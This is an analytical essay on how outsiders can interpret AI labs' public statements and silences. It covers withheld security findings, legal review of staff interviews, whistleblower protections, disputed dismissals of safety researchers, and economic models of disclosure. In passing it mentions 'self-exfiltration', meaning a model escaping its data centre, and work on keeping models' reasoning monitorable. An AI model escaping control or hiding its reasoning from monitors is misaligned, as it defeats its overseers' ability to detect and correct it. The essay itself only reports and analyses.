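A lab gains no commercial advantage by hiding something its rivals know, and does little for safety by hiding something any capable attacker could look up. Neither commercial advantage nor safety explains why OpenAI did not name a computing provider in 2025, because its deal with Microsoft had been in the news for years. Most likely, nobody at OpenAI thought the question worth answering. When two competitors agree to stay silent, as in December, it is harder to explain their silence as an attempt to beat each other, although both may still want to keep their methods from everyone else.

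It also matters whether the lab told a trusted third party. A company worried about danger should want to warn the people who can reduce it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they went to the government. Disclosure to an outsider does not prove good motives, because a lab can share a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection. Refusal is more revealing, because fear of rivals is a poor excuse for withholding a safety result from an auditor who is bound to secrecy. Sometimes an outside reviewer can report on whether the omissions matter, as happened with the redactions in Anthropic's risk report.

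A planned end to the secrecy is another sign that the stated danger is the real reason for it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker of a product 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The danger of publishing them shrinks as people install the fix, while a commercial secret may stay valuable for years. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. Its later conduct was consistent with that fear, whether or not the fear was justified. It released bigger versions in stages and published the last one that November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse.

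| What the lab withheld | Did rivals know? | Did it tell a third party? | Did it plan to disclose? | Likelier main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's size and training method, 2023 | Mostly not | It planned to tell some | No | Profit |
| Google's training computation, 2025 | Probably only roughly | Unknown | No | Profit |
| Astra's strongest hacking abilities, 2026 | Partly | Yes, trusted testers | Implied, with no date | Safety, with some commercial benefit |
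| The cryptography findings, 2026 | Two labs had findings | Yes, the US government first | No | Safety |

The cryptography findings do well on two of the tests and badly on the third. A fixed deadline would have been risky, since many organisations will need years to replace their encryption. The companies could instead have promised to publish once certain systems had switched to new encryption, or to review the question every six months. They could also have published a digital fingerprint of their findings, a short code that reveals nothing now but would later prove what they had known and when. Without any commitment, outsiders cannot tell if secrecy that was meant to be temporary has become permanent.

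### Should labs publish more?

Cryptographers have a strong tradition of openness, because a system earns trust by surviving public attempts to break it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that AI could hardly have become good at finding flaws at a better time. The world is choosing replacements for its old public-key systems, and finding a flaw in a candidate is far better before everyone depends on it. The designers of HAWK, one of the candidates, withdrew it the day after Anthropic published its attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

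Outsiders can also check published work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explained that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. More subtle results are harder to verify, and even with a computer-checked proof, an expert still has to confirm that the theorem states what it was meant to state. For the December findings, the public has to rely on the labs and a few governments.

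Partial disclosure also causes problems. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. If the companies had named the affected algorithms, a hospital or a small bank could have decided which of its systems to fix first. The secrecy also may not work for long, because two labs had already found such weaknesses.

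The argument against publishing an attack is that nobody can take it back. Defenders must replace the vulnerable encryption everywhere, because an attacker needs to exploit it only once. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so publishing a method could expose old medical records or diplomatic cables even after every system has switched to new encryption. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whom the two labs cite in their statement, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason for labs to keep looking for weaknesses, but they need not publish a working attack on the day they find it.

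The companies were probably right to withhold their methods. They had a weaker case for giving no dates or sense of scale, since a panel of independent cryptographers could have examined the findings in confidence and published a judgement of how serious they were. Such a panel had reviewed Anthropic's lattice results only days before.

Even someone who cares only about safety might want labs to keep commercial secrets such as training recipes, because publishing them would help careless developers as well as careful ones. Publishing a model's total cost, its risk tests or the overlap between its training data and its benchmarks would reveal much less. If a lab fears that several such facts together would reveal its method, it can give them to a regulator or an auditor, who can publish the conclusions.

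## Who reviews an interview or essay before the public sees it?

Lawyers, communications staff and sometimes security staff check what employees at frontier labs plan to publish or tell the media, because a researcher can't easily tell whether a sentence would break securities law or give away a trade secret. Labs rarely describe this review in public, so most of what outsiders know comes from a few employees' accounts, outside evaluators who had to go through it, and disputes that became public.

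### From the invitation to the final cut

An employee usually needs permission to give an interview. In a 2025 online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind guessed that large companies allow interviews only by people they trust not to cause damaging headlines, and stop giving permission to anyone who does. The researcher thought that giving an interview without permission was a much bigger offence than posting something provocative that happened to spread, and that a company might fire only someone who kept appearing on prominent podcasts against instructions.

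Before an interview, staff may agree on topics with the host and brief the speaker on what to avoid, including anything restricted by quiet-period rules if a share offering is near. There is little good first-hand evidence of this preparation. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Elon Musk was cautious about discussing stock listings. That sounds like the result of a legal briefing, but he may just have remembered his earlier trouble with the SEC. Podcast hosts rarely publish their rules on sharing questions in advance, so listeners usually can't tell whether a leader saw a question beforehand or ruled one out.

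Communications staff often sit in on newspaper and magazine interviews. It is unclear how often they do so at frontier labs, and on a podcast they would normally be off camera. Their presence may not matter much, because an employee who wants permission for future interviews already has a reason to be careful.

The last step before release is editing, and the DeepMind researcher wrote that communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast. Hosts have a reason to agree if they want to interview other people from the same lab. This is the best first-hand evidence on edit rights, but it comes from one person and concerns employees. There seems to be no comparable account of a lab editing an interview with its chief executive.

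Newspapers are often stricter. In 2012 *The New York Times* told its reporters to refuse if a source demanded to approve or edit quotes as a condition of an interview. The paper had earlier reported that many news organisations, including itself, had accepted such terms from political campaigns. In Germany, however, newspapers and magazines normally let the interviewee approve the text of a question-and-answer interview before it runs.

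An essay gives reviewers the most control because they can go over every word. Dario Amodei ended his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by thanking several outside experts and "many people at Anthropic" for reviewing drafts. He did not say whether any of them were lawyers or whether anyone could insist on a change.

### What reviewers take out

Outside evaluators have documented prepublication review better than the labs have. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement. It told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR also published a table of OpenAI's assurances about the model. In the table, METR disclosed only that OpenAI "shared confidential information" for the assumptions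 behind one of its forecasts, so readers cannot weigh that evidence.

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had removed from an earlier report on GPT-5: details and exact wording of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato said the cuts did not change METR's conclusions or tone, and thought such a review reasonable for a public report that was not meant as formal oversight. METR depends on OpenAI for access, so it has some reason to be polite. But it also printed the notice about the review, and a lab that wanted to hide its influence would not have approved the notice.

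Comparisons with rivals are sensitive too. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals. It had also blocked one on flaws in ChatGPT, for fear of looking hostile.

The most explicit public list of topics for review comes from Musk's settlement with the SEC over his 2018 Tesla post. Under a 2019 amendment, a securities lawyer had to approve his written statements on topics such as Tesla's finances, possible mergers, and unpublished production figures or forecasts. An AI lab's lawyers would probably add unreleased test results, model sizes and computing plans.

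Broad forecasts and statements of values usually pass review, because they give rivals nothing to copy and carry little legal risk. Warnings can pass too, but their wording matters. The DeepMind researcher explained that technical language makes an alarming claim harder to turn into a hostile headline, so an employee might say "self-exfiltration" to mean that a model could escape from the data centre. A speaker who sounds relaxed may therefore be giving a warning, which readers can miss if they don't translate the jargon.

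Review therefore makes public statements vaguer than what the speaker knows. It probably also favours flattering numbers. If a lab measures ten things and its reviewers allow two of the results into an interview, they are unlikely to choose the least impressive ones. A forecaster should remember that the company chose which figures to publish, and consider what the unpublished ones might show.

Some employees have found the limits too tight. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more advanced AI, left in October 2024 and gave constraints on publishing as one reason, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's.

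### Why chief executives are different

Reviewers work for the chief executive, who can ignore their advice. Musk bypassed review even under a court-approved settlement, and a communications department would have less power over him than a federal court order. In February 2019 he posted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year, and corrected himself a few hours later. The SEC then told a judge that he had not sought approval for a single post about Tesla since the review policy began.

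Few chief executives are so defiant, and all of them need lawyers and banks during a share offering. Still, Amodei or Sam Altman can decide at the last minute to answer a question that an employee would have to decline. A chief executive's caution is therefore better evidence of what the speaker thinks is wise to say than an employee's, which may only reflect what the company allows.

The DeepMind researcher advised people to assume that nobody who represents a large company in public is fully speaking their mind, and admitted that viewers of the researcher's own podcast appearance might draw some wrong conclusions. A critic in the same discussion thought this was dangerous, arguing that if safety researchers are allowed to appear only when they don't mention wanting the whole industry to stop, the public will think the experts are comfortable with the race.

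The researcher replied that the staff who approve interviews protect the company's image and don't decide which safety methods to use, so a timid media policy is weak evidence about how a lab handles danger. That seems right, but the critic's point still holds for the audience, because the expert sounds calmer in public than in private.

### What contracts forbid

Two kinds of contract can restrict what someone says even after they leave a lab. A confidentiality agreement covers private facts, such as a training method. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, including true criticism based on public information.

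Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement forbade them to mention that it existed, so when a former employee did not criticise OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether the agreement was the reason. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, except where that promise was mutual.

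The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to accept public disclosure when other channels had failed. Their main legal point was that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

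OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own when Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* came out in late 2025. Transformer found that OpenAI's policy offered few specific protections and routed complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. The Information reported that OpenAI has since updated the policy. It added that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic supported SB 53, but that law's protections are narrower than those in an earlier California bill whose whistleblower terms the company had criticised.

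### What the law protects

American law protects an employee much better for telling the government than for telling the public.

| Whom the employee tells | Main protection in the US |
|---|---|
| The SEC | A company may not obstruct reports of possible securities violations, whatever its contracts say |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | SB 53, for staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
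| A manager or an internal hotline | SB 53, for the same staff; federal law too, if the company is listed and the report is about securities fraud |
| An outside evaluator | Mostly the company's own permission |
| A journalist or the public | Very little |

SB 53 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken that law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. A product engineer who happens to hear something alarming may fall outside SB 53, although California's general whistleblower statute still covers reports of lawbreaking.

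Federal trade secret law has a similar gap. It gives employees immunity if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not if they give it to a newspaper. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Transformer described it as unlikely to pass soon. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

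Even a strong legal claim takes years to win. Most OpenAI employees work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and many would lose valuable shares they have not yet earned if dismissed. Fear of losing those shares probably discourages more people from speaking than the contracts do.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had brought in METR for the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

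OpenAI said it found after an investigation that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not disclose what they were. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

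The researchers gave a different reason for each dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email.
- Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

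Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail on October 8 in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making up its internal policies as it went along. They said Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. Wang had received the email access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

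Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can spot bad intentions by reading a model's written reasoning. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three denied leaking information about less monitorable models to The Information. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI never raised it with them.

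The two accounts are more compatible than the angry tone suggests. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job, and he could still have told METR something that a policy forbade. If OpenAI was writing that policy during the investigation, he could have broken it in good faith. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policy as it stood on the day to settle the matter. OpenAI may have decent reasons for not publishing them, including the privacy of the people involved, but nobody outside can check whether the word "clear" is accurate without them.

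Earlier events had made people suspicious. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI citing reports that the company may have limited the independent audit of the attack. Three days later, Altman publicly promised to give evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to retreat from that promise.

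Whatever the true reasons, the remaining staff saw colleagues lose their jobs over rules they may not have known existed, so they will probably be more careful with evaluators and journalists. If OpenAI's safety researchers now say less in public, that is poor evidence that they have become less worried.

### The Coxon resignation

On September 8, a month before the letter, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

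In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explained that the researcher argued the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it.

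An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. Amodei went further, saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) concluded from this that the dispute was never about the facts. That is mostly fair, since Amodei accepts the danger. He thinks Anthropic should keep building while it pushes for an industry-wide slowdown, whereas Coxon thinks private companies should not make that choice on their own.

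Coxon's main claims contained no test scores, training methods or release dates. A former employee can make such general accusations without breaching a confidentiality agreement, but outsiders can check little of what they say. Coxon's sincerity is easier to judge because he left about two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested in November. Giving them up shows that he meant what he said, but not that he is right about superintelligence.

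The 10% figure in Hubinger's post added little, because Amodei had already given a range of 10% to 25%. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is much more informative, because he is well placed to know the company's present position and the admission embarrassed his employer while it was preparing to sell shares. It is unknown whether anyone at Anthropic reviewed the post before publication. If someone did, Anthropic allowed a damaging statement; if not, the public got a senior researcher's view without the usual review.

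The two cases don't show which lab is more tolerant, because Hubinger expressed an opinion, while OpenAI accused its researchers of mishandling information. A fair comparison would need an OpenAI employee who made an equally blunt public statement, or an Anthropic employee accused of sharing too much with an evaluator.

Companies also learn from such episodes. ContentGrip, a trade site for marketers, advised firms to list the employees who might publicly back a critic and to have approved statements ready, but not to muzzle those employees. If labs prepare this way, the next employee who publicly agrees with a departing colleague may already have discussed it with the communications team.

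### Remarks, cuts and refusals

People who follow the labs closely often look for moments when review seems to have failed. Three examples show how much these can reveal.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI infrastructure. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had muddied her point. Such an unscripted remark is decent evidence that people inside the company have discussed a subject. OpenAI had indeed written to the White House nine days earlier, asking it to extend a tax credit to AI data centres and suggesting loan guarantees for some manufacturers. But the remark did not show that OpenAI had decided to seek a guarantee of its own debts. People also misspeak, and a slip sounds more revealing than a prepared answer even when it is less accurate.

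Cuts are harder to interpret. In 2024 Stanford University took down a video of a talk in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, blamed the company's slow progress in AI partly on staff working from home. Schmidt said he had misspoken. The removal showed that he regretted the remark, but the reason might have been that it was false, that it was rude, or that it was true and came from a major shareholder. Viewers knew about this cut only because the video was already public. An edit made before release normally leaves no trace, and a visible jump in a recording may only remove a coughing fit. A transcript that includes a passage missing from the video is better evidence, because it shows what was cut.

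When a leader refuses to answer a question, the audience at least learns what the leader did not want to discuss. In a podcast interview in the autumn of 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with a reported $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied that revenue was well above that figure, offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares and said "enough". He was clearly annoyed, but listeners could not tell from that whether OpenAI could pay. He may have lacked a good answer, or he may have had one that depended on a confidential forecast. A refusal is more informative if the leader has freely answered the same question before and no new legal or contractual reason explains the change.

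## When does a statement or a silence carry information?

Lab leaders have reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet, and their listeners know it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly using job applicants, salespeople and company managers as examples. Their models help forecasters because each one specifies when a listener can learn something from a speaker who has a stake in what the listener believes.

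### What cheap talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk, such as a leader's remark that the next model is impressive, can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. In the paper's model, the speaker knows a number that the listener does not, and the listener knows how biased the speaker is. After hearing from the speaker, the listener takes an action that affects them both.

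Suppose a model's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and its lab's leader wants the public to overestimate it by 10 points. If leaders announced specific scores, they would add 10 points, listeners would learn to subtract them, and leaders would then add more, so the scores would soon carry no information.

However, listeners can still believe a leader who uses only two vague messages, "modest" for scores below 30 and "impressive" for scores above. Listeners estimate 15 after "modest" and 65 after "impressive". A leader whose model scores 30 wants them to estimate 40, which is 25 points from both estimates, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Leaders with weaker models do better saying "modest" and leaders with stronger ones do better saying "impressive", so no leader gains by lying.

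With a bias of only 2 points, as many as five different messages can work. With a bias of 25 points or more, listeners learn nothing. The messages are also less precise in the direction of the bias. In the example, "impressive" covers 70 points of the scale and "modest" covers 30, so a forecaster learns more from a leader who plays down a model than from one who praises it. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof, which they fixed in a published correction, but the theorem is right.)

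If a leader wants the highest possible estimate whatever the truth is, perhaps because the company is raising money next week, the bias is too large for cheap talk to convey any information. But the model leaves out reputation. A leader who expects to give interviews for another ten years has a reason to be accurate that one about to sell the company lacks.

### Signals that cost something

When talk is too easy to be believed, a speaker can instead do something that takes money or effort. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can tell good applicants from poor ones when they can't observe ability before hiring. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. The less productive workers must spend 1 in money and effort for each unit of education, while the more productive ones spend only a half.

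Suppose an employer assumes that workers with at least 1.5 units of education are more productive, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 on that education to earn an extra 1, so they don't get it. More productive workers would spend only 0.75, so they do. The employer's assumption is then correct, even if the education taught nobody anything useful.

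The employer could learn something from education only because it cost one group more than the other. If it had cost both the same, they would have made the same choice. Anthropic's computing contracts meet Spence's condition fairly well, but a page of safety principles does not, because a careless lab can publish one as easily as a careful lab.

Signalling can also be wasteful. If half the workers were productive and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone 1.5. With signalling, the productive workers end up with 1.25 after paying for their education, and the others get 1. Labs could similarly sign ever larger contracts to prove their confidence and all end up worse off.

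### When silence means bad news

Securities filings and audited test results differ from interviews because false statements in them are risky or easy to expose. Economists usually model such cases by assuming that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to two papers from 1981.

The simplest example in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) is a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may be vague. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If the seller makes no promise, the buyer assumes the box is empty.

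Suppose an outside auditor gives four labs safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and lets each lab decide whether to publish its own. If nobody publishes, the public assumes each lab has the average score, 60, so the labs with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average of the other two is 40, so the lab with 50 then publishes as well. Only the lab with 30 stays silent, and the public can infer that it has the lowest score. Economists call this unravelling.

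*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers that the others are no better than the worst one reported. The same reasoning works well for the announcement of a new AI model. If a lab ran 50 comparable tests and its launch page shows ten, a reader should suspect that the model did no better on the other 40 than on the weakest of the ten.

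Full unravelling requires that the speaker has the information and that listeners know this. Disclosure itself must not burden the speaker, and listeners must be able to check the information easily. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An audited test score is more like the diamond's weight, while a chief executive's description of astonishing internal results is more like the doctor's claim.

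### Why silence is often ambiguous

Nine companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index did not publish pre-release risk tests at launch. Under full unravelling, the public would conclude that their results were terrible. But some of them may not have run the tests, and so had no results to hide.

Dye (1985) made this point about company managers in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. If investors are unsure whether a manager knows anything, a manager with bad news can stay quiet and be mistaken for one with no news. Suppose scores again range evenly from 0 to 100, and half of all companies have run the test. Companies that score above about 41 publish and the others keep quiet. The public's estimate of a silent company's score is also about 41, only a little below the average of 50. If 90% of companies had run the test, the estimate would fall to 24. Silence therefore suggests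 a much worse score when everyone knows that a lab has run the test, for example because a law requires it.

An outside discovery can expose a company that has been hiding in this way. Suppose a journalist reports a serious incident at a lab, and the lab promptly publishes detailed logs showing that it was less serious than people feared. The lab very likely had the logs all along. Jung and Kwon (1988) drew this inference about managers and investors in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

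Unravelling also stops if disclosure harms the company, most obviously by helping its rivals. Robert Verrecchia showed this in 1983 with a model in which investors know how large that harm is. A company publishes only if its reputation gains more than the disclosure harms it. With scores from 0 to 100 and harm equal to 10 points, companies that score below 20 stay silent and the public's estimate for them is 10. If the harm rises to 30 points, companies that score below 60 stay silent and the estimate is 30. A lab may therefore withhold quite good results if they would teach its competitors a lot.

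Outsiders rarely know how much a lab would lose by disclosing something. *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs* (Bird, 2018) models this uncertainty. A company that would lose little by publishing can then conceal a bad result, because investors may think it is protecting a valuable secret. Companies with real secrets suffer because investors suspect them of hiding bad results. A lab with a genuine reason for silence therefore benefits if outsiders can confirm that reason.

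Bird's model also has a second period, so disclosing once partly commits a company to disclosing again. After a company publishes, investors infer that publishing does it little harm, and they judge it more harshly if it later stops. Anthropic, for example, disclosed how long its attack on HAWK took and what it cost, so its omission of such figures in December looks more suspicious than it would from a lab that never publishes them. But the US government's involvement in December is a good reason to judge the omission less harshly.

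### How far a silence should move an estimate

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has made a breakthrough and an 80% chance that its leader is free to speak. The leader would announce a breakthrough if free to speak, and never announces one that doesn't exist. The leader says nothing.

Out of 100 such labs, 50 have a breakthrough, and 40 of those announce it. The other 10 are silent, and so are the 50 labs with nothing to announce. So 10 of the 60 silent labs have a breakthrough, and when a lab is silent, the forecaster lowers the estimated chance that it has one from 50% to about 17%.

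Now suppose a legal or security limit leaves the leader only a 10% chance of being free to speak. Then 5 of the 50 labs with a breakthrough announce it, and the other 45 are among the 95 silent labs. Silence lowers the estimated chance of a breakthrough only from 50% to about 47%.

If *p* is the estimate before the silence and *f* is the chance that a leader with a breakthrough is free to announce it, the general formula is:

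*estimate after silence = p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)*

| Chance that the leader is free to speak | Silent labs with a breakthrough, out of all silent labs | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| 80% | 10 of 60 | 17% |
| 50% | 25 of 75 | 33% |
| 10% | 45 of 95 | 47% |
| 0% | 50 of 100 | 50% |

So a known constraint makes silence less informative. The likelihood ratio for silence is 1 − *f*, which is 0.2 for the leader who is probably free and 0.9 for the one who probably is not.

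A forecaster who isn't sure whether a limit applies should average the possible chances that the speaker is free to speak before using the formula. If 80% and 10% seem equally plausible, the average is 45% and the estimate after silence is about 35%.

Repeated silence adds little information if the cause is the same each time. If a contract keeps a leader silent in March, it will probably still do so in December, so it would be a mistake to apply the formula ten times and conclude that the lab has nothing.

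A limit on what a lab can say can also be evidence. Officials may ask for secrecy because a lab has discovered something, whereas a quiet period applies whether or not it has. Suppose officials would silence 90% of the labs with a dangerous breakthrough and only 10% of the others. A forecaster who put the chance of such a breakthrough at 50% should then raise it to 90% on learning that officials have silenced the lab.

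When a lab is asked about bad news, a refusal to comment is evidence that the news is true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab has had a serious incident this year. When asked, a lab without an incident would say so 70% of the time and otherwise decline to comment, while a lab with one would always decline. A refusal then raises the estimate from 20% to 45%. But if lawyers usually forbid any answer, so that a lab without an incident would say so only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the estimate only to 22%.

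### Speaking to several audiences at once

Lab leaders often have to reassure regulators, attract staff and impress investors with the same statement. Amodei's line about showing that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially" appeals to all three. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) explains that a second audience can make a speaker either more honest or less honest.

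Suppose only a lab's leader knows whether its new model is strong or weak. The leader wants investors to think it is strong and regulators to think it is weak. In private meetings, the leader would tell each group what suits the company, so neither would learn anything. In public, the leader has to give both groups the same answer. The invented numbers below show how much the leader gains or loses by telling each audience the truth instead of the opposite.

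| The model is really | Investors | Regulators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Weak | −2 | +4 | +2 |

Both totals are positive, so the leader tells the truth in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this result mutual discipline. When the model is weak, the loss with investors is small because customers would soon have found out anyway.

If the regulators had little power, their column might be −1 and +1. A leader with a weak model would lose 1 by being honest, so they would call it strong. Investors could no longer believe the claim. So regulators with real power may make a leader's statements to investors more credible, even if the regulators never check them.

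A lab leader's public claims are also more useful to outsiders when the lab's own researchers hear them. Those researchers often know when a claim about the lab is false, so a leader who wants them to stay has a reason to avoid false claims.

But another audience can also prevent honest communication. Farrell and Gibbons cite recommendation letters, which may be less frank if the candidate will read them, and summit meetings between heads of state. Similarly, a lab might be candid with an outside evaluator in private but say nothing useful in public because its rivals are listening.

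Sometimes a leader does best by staying vague. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who will promote one of two employees and wants to keep both. If each would rather stay in hope of the promotion than leave too early, the boss gains by not revealing the choice. A lab is in a similar position if uncertain investors tend to buy and uncertain regulators tend to wait. A clear answer about the model's strength would either put off investors or prompt regulators to act.

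These results assume very rational people, but there is some evidence that real people also respond to a second audience. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found that adding a second listener changed what the speaker communicated to the first.

### Are warnings of catastrophe marketing?

Critics have long suspected that lab leaders warn of catastrophe because it is good for business. One version of the argument is that the warnings also advertise the technology to investors, because an AI that could end civilisation sounds like one that could do almost any job.

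An AI's most dangerous abilities may be the same ones that customers pay for, whereas a tendency to crash does not make a plane more useful. Defenders' common response that no airline advertises by talking about crashes is therefore weak.

The other version concerns regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. A licence or a compulsory audit that a large lab could easily afford might stop a start-up from competing. Sacks repeated the charge when Amodei outlined legislation in November 2026. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, had argued in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with open-source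 models.

There are three main replies. One is that the warnings have a political cost, as Anthropic told investors after Trump attacked Amodei.

Anthropic has also lost government business over its principles. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut ties with Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. But that dispute was about how the military could use Claude, so it is only indirect evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings about extinction.

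The last reply is that some leaders gave the same warnings before they had much to sell. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, then a tiny start-up, called AI his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". These early warnings make it unlikely that they invented the concern to sell products. They don't rule out every self-interested motive, because OpenAI soon raised money and recruited researchers partly by promising a safer alternative to Google.

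One test from the economics of signalling is whether a leader who didn't believe a warning would still find it worth giving. Suppose warnings bring a lab $2 billion in business and cost it $3 billion. A leader who cares only about money keeps quiet, while one who also cares enough about alerting the public speaks up, so a warning is good evidence of sincerity. If warnings instead bring in $4 billion at the same cost, both leaders give them and listeners cannot tell the two apart.

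Nobody has good estimates of these amounts. Anthropic's record share offering shows that its warnings did not ruin it, but not that they helped. But warnings have clearly become riskier politically. In May 2023 senators of both parties were friendly when Altman proposed a federal licensing agency for powerful AI. The Trump administration has been much more hostile to such ideas, so a warning from 2025 or 2026 is better evidence of sincerity than a similar one from 2023.

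### Observations that would separate the two

| What to look at | If the warnings are sincere | If they are strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Private emails and internal forecasts | Leaders express similar fears in private | Leaders show little fear, or discuss how warnings help the company |
| The rules the lab supports | The rules bind the lab itself and spare small rivals | The rules mostly burden others |
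| What happens when warnings become expensive | They continue | They fade |
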